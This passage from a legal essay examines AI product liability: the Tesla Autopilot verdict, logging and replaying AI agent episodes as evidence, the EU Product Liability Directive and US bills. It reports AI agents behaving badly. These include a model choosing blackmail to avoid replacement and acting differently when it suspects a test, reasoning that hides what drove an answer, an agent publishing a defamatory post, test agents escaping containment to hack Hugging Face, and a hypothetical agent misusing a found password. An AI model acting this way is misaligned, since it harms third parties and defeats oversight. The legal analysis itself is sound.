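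The plaintiffs got better evidence from the car's logs. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. Each lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he would pull over, shift into Park and back, and switch Autopilot on again. This took two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from another lockout.

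Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, concluded that a one-week suspension after each lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later lockout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom found the reply persuasive but left it to the jury. She reasoned that a stricter rule would have either made McGee more careful or suspended him more often. She also noted that Florida law allows an injury to have several proximate causes if each was a substantial factor.

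The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million (Reuters, 2025). McGee owes nothing under the verdict because he was not a defendant. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, bringing its total to about $243 million.

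The split of fault would have mattered even more if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that under most states' rules a driver with this much of the fault would collect nothing. The driver's fault does not bar a bystander from collecting damages.

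Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal is listed as pending by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that filed a brief for Tesla. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, which would reduce them to about $128 million. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March.

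### The missing snapshot

The disputed file was a "collision snapshot", a package of camera, sensor and software data that a Tesla compiles after a crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot automatically and that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted.

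Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and for an augmented video, which adds the software's detections to the camera footage. Tesla gave them ordinary video and some logs, but maintained the car had never sent it the complete snapshot. Tesla had searched its index using the identifiers for the car's Autopilot computer and the trip and found no entry, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

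In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. They enlisted a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. By his account, Tesla suggested turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected because starting it could trigger software updates and destroy evidence. Deleting a file often removes only the entry that points to it, so the contents survive until the computer overwrites them.

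He worked instead from a forensic copy, a duplicate of everything on the storage chip. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. He then made the augmented video. He did not testify, so the jury heard about the forensic work from others, including Moore.

Tesla accepted that it had the snapshot all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Law360 reports that David Shoemaker, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, though he didn't know how or why.

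### What the video let the jury decide

In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and plans a path through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs also said radar data would show the car had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet. The jury could therefore consider the specific failure that the software had detected the obstacles but neither sounded an alarm nor used the emergency brakes.

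In Moore's opinion, an alarm or automatic braking at the moment of detection would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. The recorded distances allow a rough check. At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second. The check assumes that a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and that full braking stops the car in about 160 feet.

| Distance at detection | Time to impact | If an alarm sounds and the driver brakes | If the car brakes at once |
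|---|---|---|---|
| 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | stops in time | stops in time |
| 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | hits at about 55 mph | just stops |
| 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | hits at 62 mph | hits at about 33 mph |

An alarm would have prevented the crash only if the radar figure is right and the software could have acted on it. Even then, a driver reaching for the floor might have needed more than 1.5 seconds to react. Automatic braking had a better chance, but Tesla argued that no car sold in 2019 could reliably brake for the side of a parked vehicle at that speed in the dark.

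Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the same video helped the company because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to stop. Both sides can be right about the video, and the jury's division of fault is consistent with both readings.

Tesla now argues that Bloom should have kept the jury from hearing about the dispute over the missing data. This is a serious argument for a new trial, because a careless search of a server in 2023 is not evidence that a car's software was defective in 2019. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably affected the verdict significantly.

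### Sanctions for late and lost evidence

Before the trial, the plaintiffs asked Bloom for a default judgment, which would have made Tesla liable without a trial on fault, or, failing that, to treat the defect as proven. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows such penalties when a party disobeys a discovery order. But judges usually require wilful or bad-faith disobedience, harm to the other side's case, and reason to think a lighter penalty would not be enough.

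Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but had not acted in bad faith, and the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent on lawyers and experts to obtain and test the data. The penalty was reasonable on those findings, but it gives a company little reason to search harder. If the hacker had failed to recover the data, the plaintiffs could not have shown grounds for a penalty.

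Rule 37(e) applies when a party expected a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records, and the lost records cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable or deciding the case against that party.

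Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a case that did end in default. WeRide, a self-driving company, sued a rival, AllRide. AllRide left an automatic deletion setting on, which destroyed its emails from before mid-March 2019. It discovered this in June and told the court in August, the night before a hearing on six requests for evidence. Tesla fared worse in another Florida case over a death. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that in October 2025 a judge found Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023. Tesla did not produce 123,000 pages of test documents, photographs and videos until July 2025.

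These rules don't require a company to create a record, or to keep one before it has reason to expect a lawsuit. If a company routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and the victim first complains on day 31, she may have no evidence and no grounds for sanctions.

### A record for AI agents

This gap matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with tools. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent reads an email from a fraudster posing as a supplier, changes the supplier's bank details and sends $40,000. The firm blames the agent's developer, which had added a hidden instruction to finish tasks without asking the user questions. To investigate that claim, an expert would need these records:

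| Item | Question it answers | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which system acted, and can anyone run it again? | Developer |
| Instructions | What had the developer and the firm told it to do? | Developer and firm |
| Context | What had it read, including the fraudulent email and stored notes? | Whoever runs the agent |
| Tool calls | What did it do, in what order, and what came back? | Whoever runs the agent, and the bank |
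| Permissions | Could it change bank details, and who allowed that? | Firm |
| Random seed | Which random draws produced this particular run? | Whoever runs the model |
| Human approvals | Who approved the payment, and what did the screen show them? | Firm |

The last item corresponds, for an agent, to McGee's lockouts. A jury might put most of the fault on the firm if its bookkeeper approved the payment after a clear warning that the bank details were new. Her approval would be much weaker evidence of the firm's fault if she saw only "Pay invoice 881?"

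*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) similarly groups the causes of incidents into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious text that the agent reads; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To help investigators distinguish them, the paper recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them on request. In the example, the email is a contextual factor and the developer's instruction is a system factor. A log can show that both were present, but not how much each contributed.

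An investigator also has to find the right log. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to link an agent's actions to the people or companies behind it. If the payment carried such an identifier, the bank could tell the firm which agent had ordered it and whom to ask for the records.

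Having an identifier for a record does not guarantee that a search will find it. Tesla had two identifiers for McGee's snapshot, and its search under both found nothing. The plaintiffs succeeded because the police had kept the wrecked car's computer, which held a second copy. An agent that runs entirely on a developer's servers leaves no such copy with anyone else. The developer could at least send the user a hash of each log, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash would not reveal the log's contents, but the user could later use it to prove that the log had existed and check whether anyone had altered it.

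### Replaying the episode

With a full record, an expert can do something that was impossible with McGee, which is to run the same episode again without the disputed feature. She restores the agent to its state just before it opened the email and connects it to a simulated bank. She runs the episode 200 times with the developer's instruction and 200 times without it. The agent pays the fraudster in 30 runs with the instruction and in 6 without it:

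excess share = (30 − 6) ÷ 30 = 80%

This is the probability-of-causation formula from the *Raine* section with a relative risk of 5. The comparison is much cleaner than one between people who use chatbots and people who don't, because the two sets of runs differ only in the instruction. The 95 per cent range for the share is roughly 53 to 91 per cent, so even the low end meets the "more likely than not" standard. With only 20 runs per set, the expert would expect about three bad payments against one or none, too few to tell whether the instruction made a difference.

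The developer might point out that 170 of the 200 runs with the instruction ended safely. This is relevant to whether the instruction was unreasonably dangerous, but the jury has to decide whether it caused the loss the firm has already suffered, and the safe runs don't settle that.

The two sides would probably also argue about what to compare the instruction with. The firm might replace it with an order to telephone the supplier before changing any bank details. If only one run in 200 then goes wrong, the excess share rises to 97 per cent. The developer could object that few products worked that way at the time. The right comparison depends on the defect that the firm alleges, so the expert should choose the comparison before running the test.

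If the log includes the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, she can also run each seed with and without the instruction. Suppose 26 of the 30 bad payments disappear when she removes the instruction, but two new ones appear. The totals are still 30 and 6, but she now has evidence that the instruction sometimes prevents a bad payment. The pairing is imperfect because once the two runs' text diverges, they use their random draws for different choices.

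*Benavides* suggests how a judge might treat such a test. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, had driven three other makes of car towards a target to show that their safety systems would not have prevented the crash. Bloom applied a rule that a re-creation must be substantially similar to the original event. She excluded his daytime runs at 25 mph towards the back of a target, but admitted night runs at about 60 mph towards the side of one. She left smaller differences, such as missing road signs, for cross-examination. A replay with the real email and permissions would have a good chance of being admitted under this rule, but one with a made-up email might not.

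### When the replay is unreliable

A replay needs the original model, because a newer one may respond quite differently to the same instruction. But developers regularly retire models. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4 from its German chatbot service before the *GEMA* hearing. A developer can still keep a model after withdrawing it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

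The websites that an agent used will also have changed, so the expert needs saved copies of the pages. Even then, an agent may open a page in the replay that it never opened in the original episode, especially in the runs without the instruction, which are less like the original. The expert would then have to build a substitute page and report how many results depended on it.

A missing seed is less serious. Nobody can reproduce the exact run without it, but the expert can still estimate how often each version fails. Even with random draws switched off, a model may give different replies to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, report sending a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the draws off and getting 80 different replies. The replies differed because the calculations varied slightly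 with how many other requests the server was handling. After the researchers changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 replies were identical.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

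If the agent suspects it is being tested, the effect on the excess share depends on whether that suspicion changes the number of bad payments in both sets of runs by the same proportion. If it halves them, from 30 and 6 to 15 and 3, the share is still 80 per cent. If it reduces the 30 to 8 and leaves the 6 unchanged, the share falls to 25 per cent. The expert can reduce the problem by using the original files and realistic tools, and by checking whether the agent's text refers to a test.

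### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log may contain it. If the agent wrote "I must not ask the user, so I will pay now", the firm's lawyer would show that line to the jury. The line is useful evidence, but the reasoning it states may not be what caused the payment.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39 per cent. So written reasoning that does not mention the developer's instruction would be weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. If the reasoning does mention the instruction, the expert can test its effect by running the episode again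 without it.

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, may eventually provide more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the internal activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence of cause because they changed one step and observed the result. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An expert who relied on it under Rule 702 would have to explain why the disputed episode belonged to that quarter.

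### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object to keeping such detailed records, because an agent that pays bills may read medical invoices and private emails from people who have nothing to do with a later lawsuit. The developer or the firm could encrypt the logs, delete them after a fixed period unless someone reports harm, and let outsiders see them only under a court order, as with the ChatGPT conversations in New York. Choosing the period is difficult because a firm may not notice a false payment until its accountant checks the books at the end of the year.

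Cost is a weaker objection for text. A long episode of one million tokens takes up about four megabytes. A million such episodes would fill four terabytes, which costs about $80 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. If each episode also includes 100 megabytes of screenshots, the bill rises to about $2,000 a month. At $5 each, 400 replays would cost $2,000, probably less than an expert's fee for a few days' work.

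Developers may also regard their instructions and weights as trade secrets. The firm's expert could run a replay without a copy of the weights by using the developer's computers under a confidentiality order, or the judge could appoint a neutral expert to run it. The firm would still need enough access to check that the developer had supplied the right model and settings. Tesla's search for the snapshot is a good reason not to rely on even an honest developer's word alone. Outsiders may not be able to correct such a mistake next time. Tesla has tightened access to its crash data, greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui, and he said he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

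## The EU Product Liability Directive: shifting the burden of proof by law

In the cases so far, a party that could not prove a necessary step usually lost, even if its opponent held the records. Legislators can change this by telling courts what to assume when proof is missing. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does this for people injured by defective products, including software. In some circumstances, a court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, unless the company shows otherwise.

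EU member states must write the Directive's rules into their own laws by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

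The new rules apply to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive, which has no such presumptions. Companies and claimants will probably argue about whether a new model is a new product or an update to an older chatbot.

### Who is liable, and for what

Liability under the Directive is strict. The claimant has to show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider any reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

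Recital 13 of the directive's preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a small company builds a health app on another developer's model and a defect in the model injures someone, both companies may be liable, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

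### What the company must disclose

Under Article 9, if a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court must do so, as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. It has to consider trade secrets and can take steps to keep them confidential. The company can also obtain evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs that evidence for its defence.

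American plaintiffs already have discovery, but in many European countries the requirement to disclose evidence is a large change. Belgium's government accepts that the requirement goes beyond its existing rules, according to Reed Smith. The court can also order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, so a developer might have to produce a summary of its safety tests instead of several terabytes of raw results.

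Article 9 covers only evidence the company has, so it does not require a developer to keep the kind of log that helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*.

### When a court presumes the rest

Article 10 starts from the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if any one of these is true:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9;
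- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The directive's disclosure rule is stricter than the American one. In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom declined to treat the defect as proven when Tesla failed to hand over crash data, partly because she found negligence rather than bad faith. Article 10 doesn't mention the company's state of mind, so a careless failure to disclose may be enough for a court to presume a defect.

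Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "typically consistent with the defect in question". A fire clearly fits that description when the defect is a faulty battery, but a suicide might not when the defect is a chatbot's readiness to agree with users, because suicide has many causes.

A separate rule deals with technical complexity. It applies when a claimant, even after disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both. If she shows that what she is struggling to prove is likely, the court must presume it. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show these difficulties.

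The rule's effect depends largely on what "likely" means, and the Directive gives no percentage. If it means more likely than not, the rule will change little in countries that already use that standard, but it could matter in Germany, where the usual standard is higher. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and this may conflict with the Directive's ban on national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

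The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with tests showing that the product was safe or evidence that something else caused the injury. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, though countries may restrict this defence and Finland excludes it. If the company still controls the software, it cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

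### A poisonous mushroom

Suppose a woman in Hungary photographs a wild mushroom and asks a new AI foraging app whether she can eat it. The app identifies it as an edible species, but it is a death cap. She eats it and needs a liver transplant. The table compares her claim under the directive with the same claim under ordinary US negligence law.

| Step | Under the Directive | Under US negligence law |
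|---|---|---|
| Damage | She proves the liver injury. | She proves the liver injury. |
| Fault | She doesn't need to prove any. | She must prove that the company owed her a duty of care and was careless. |
| Access to tests and logs | She makes a plausible case, and the court orders proportionate disclosure. | She files a plausible complaint and uses discovery. |
| The company withholds its tests | The court presumes a defect. | The judge chooses a penalty, and the harshest usually require bad faith. |
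| The tests are too complex to settle the matter | The court presumes a defect if she shows that one is likely. | She loses unless carelessness is more likely than not. |
| Causation | Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the poisoning. | She must prove that she probably would not have eaten the mushroom otherwise. |
| She ignored a warning | The court may reduce or refuse compensation. | Most states reduce her damages, and some may refuse them. |

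The difference is greatest when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose that an hour before she opened the app, she had sent a friend a picture of the mushroom with the message "Dinner?" She may already have decided to eat it, or she may have been waiting for advice. If the judge thinks both are equally likely, she loses in the United States but should win under the Directive, provided national law requires the company to disprove causation and not merely raise a doubt about it.

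All of this assumes that bad advice can make a product defective. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was separate from the printed paper. Recital 13 of the new Directive also excludes information itself from product liability. An app developer could cite both, but the woman has a good answer, since the software's function is to identify mushrooms and the software produced the mistake. Her argument would be harder to make about a general chatbot that repeated an error from a website.

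An American case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is even closer. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. An AI developer differs from a publisher in that it builds and tests the system that writes the answer, but the woman would have to persuade the court that this difference justified liability before causation mattered.

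### What the Directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a case like *Raine* could qualify. The Directive doesn't cover data used for professional purposes or property used exclusively for work.

A claimant can recover earnings lost because of an injury, but not pure economic loss, which is a financial loss without any injury or damage to property. The firm whose AI agent paid $40,000 to a fraudster therefore could not claim under the Directive. Neither could a novelist whose sales fell because of AI-generated books, since copyright infringement is not one of the listed kinds of damage. Under recital 24, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability. These claimants must rely on other laws, which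 the Directive leaves in place.

In September 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which was never adopted, for claims based on fault. Companies as well as people could have used it to claim for any damage that national law compensates. If a company refused to give evidence about a high-risk AI system to someone considering a claim, that person could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing. If the company then disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care.

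The proposal also let a court presume that a company's fault had influenced the system's output if the claimant showed the fault and the influence was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The defrauded firm could have used the presumption to connect a developer's careless instruction with the agent's decision to pay. The firm would still have had to prove that the payment caused its loss, which is easy with a bank transfer, but a family in a case like *Raine* would find it hard to prove that the output caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

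### Paying without proof

The main argument for presumptions is that the company holds the evidence. A developer can consult its safety tests and run its model again, while the user may have only a screenshot. American courts have sometimes accepted similar reasoning. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against the doctors and nurses in charge of him, and left them to explain what had happened. Presumptions also encourage companies to keep good records, because they will need those records to rebut the presumption.

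This argument is stronger for defects than for causation. The foraging app's developer can find out how often the app mistakes death caps for edible species, but it has no special knowledge of whether one woman would have eaten the mushroom anyway. She knows much more about that, yet the presumption puts the burden on the company. The company's right to request evidence from her, such as her messages from that evening, reduces this problem, but the company can't obtain a record of what she was thinking.

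The most serious objection is that companies will pay for injuries they did not cause. Suppose 100 people have similar claims and a defect caused 40 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which. If the claimants must prove causation, all 100 lose, including the 40 the defect injured. If the court presumes causation and the company can't rebut it, all 100 win, including the 60 it did not injure. The presumption produces fewer mistakes only if the defect caused more than half of the injuries. Judges can therefore answer much of the objection by reading "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent. That would not help with the presumption for typical damage, which doesn't require the claimant to show that causation is likely.

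A related complaint is that strict liability would discourage innovation. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out in response that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good defence when the claimant has proved causation, but it doesn't justify payments to the other 60 people.

Small firms may also struggle to pay for disclosure, experts and insurance. The Directive limits disclosure to what is proportionate, and it lets a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software agree not to seek repayment from that firm. But small firms are not exempt from claims by the injured person. That seems right, because someone who needs a liver transplant is harmed just as badly if the app came from a start-up.

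A start-up that builds on a large developer's model may have to compensate the user in full, and its contract may prevent it from recovering any of that money from the developer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill for US states that would void contracts of this kind.

### American proposals

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on who pays when both the developer and the user shaped a model's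 behaviour.

Like the Directive, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, treats AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. If a developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company that deployed the system could be liable instead.

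The claimant would still bear the usual burden of proof under the bill's text, as reproduced on congress.wiki. To prove a defective design, she would normally also have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. The woman with the mushroom might propose an app that never describes a wild mushroom as safe to eat.

Other bills concentrate on fault. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Such a duty could remove the obstacle that the mushroom hunters met in *Winter*. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even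 if they had taken reasonable care. A plaintiff would then need no evidence of carelessness, but she would still need evidence of what caused her injury.

The SAFE AI Act is mainly a safety bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. A discussion draft followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help a bystander harmed by an AI agent, but it might not help the woman with the mushroom, who asked the app for advice herself.

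The bill's safety standards could also help plaintiffs, because in many states breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. This is similar to the Directive's presumption for products that don't meet safety rules. Mandatory incident reports could also give plaintiffs evidence that a developer knew about a problem. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

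The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, takes the opposite approach by protecting developers from lawsuits if they publish information about their training data and testing. VentureBeat reports that doctors and lawyers who use AI would remain liable to their patients and clients. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose team advised on the draft and tentatively endorsed it, objected that a company could accept liability and keep its specifications secret. That choice would carry little risk if plaintiffs couldn't prove their cases without the secret information. It would be riskier under Article 10, because a court would presume that a company's product was defective if the company refused to disclose relevant evidence.

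## Harm done by an autonomous AI agent: could a court decide the case?

Presumptions help only a claimant who knows whom to sue, and in February 2026 Scott Shambaugh did not know. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the free charting program Matplotlib, had rejected a code change from an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The project accepts new code only with the involvement of a human who can show that they understand it. Willison (2026) describes the change in *12th February 2026* as a minor speed improvement. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as facts.

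The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no central company could identify its owner or shut it down. Shambaugh's best evidence was the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours into that period, which suggests that no human was typing.

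The operator later came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. The operator said they had told it to fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog, and had mostly sent it brief replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent's written instructions described it as a programming god and included an order not to stand down, but no order to attack anyone. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the post, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had posed as an AI.

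Shambaugh's posts describe no lawsuit. To sue for defamation, he could have filed against an unnamed "Doe" and asked the court to order GitHub to hand over the account details. He would have had to show that the post made a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure is usually an opinion. Whether the agent acted on its own would have mattered less in court than it does to AI researchers, because an operator who ordered the post would be responsible for it, and one who let the agent publish attacks without reading them was arguably careless. Suing a model's developer would have been much harder, because the operator had switched between several companies' models and no single company had a full record.

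### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

In a larger incident, the plaintiffs know whose agents were responsible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased model with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) takes its count of agents from an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

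Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI, including its AI agents, from accessing other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face has not sued. LASST relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST claims it lost dozens of staff hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack on Hugging Face.

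A few dozen hours may be enough of an injury in California, whose Supreme Court accepted a similar one in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' group had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The US Supreme Court refused to let organisations gain standing in federal court this way in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). OpenAI could still argue that LASST briefs people about dangerous technology anyway.

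California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show any loss to the state in his suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community at large. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give his office the details. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to change the company's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according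 to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

The plaintiffs have a detailed account of what OpenAI's agents did because the company published a technical report on the attack. But OpenAI chose much of what outsiders could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, although LASST says the agents had reached the internet by 26 May.

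Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under a section reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so a plaintiff has to prove the rest of her case.

### A stranger's photographs

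Suppose a three-person design firm in California builds an agent on a large developer's model and tells it to delete old files to cut the firm's storage bill. In a shared folder, the agent finds a password that a freelance contractor left there by mistake. The password opens the storage account of a wildlife photographer the firm has never heard of, and the agent deletes 40,000 of her pictures.

The photographer can sue the firm that deployed the agent, the developer of the model and the contractor. She can't sue the agent itself, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The developer's contract with the firm probably limits what the firm can claim from the developer, but the photographer never signed that contract.

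**What duty did they breach?** She doesn't need a contract with any of them to sue for negligence. In its analysis of the bill that became the new law on AI defences, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by not taking ordinary care in managing their property. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a related duty not to injure other people's property.

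To decide what ordinary care requires, judges sometimes use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

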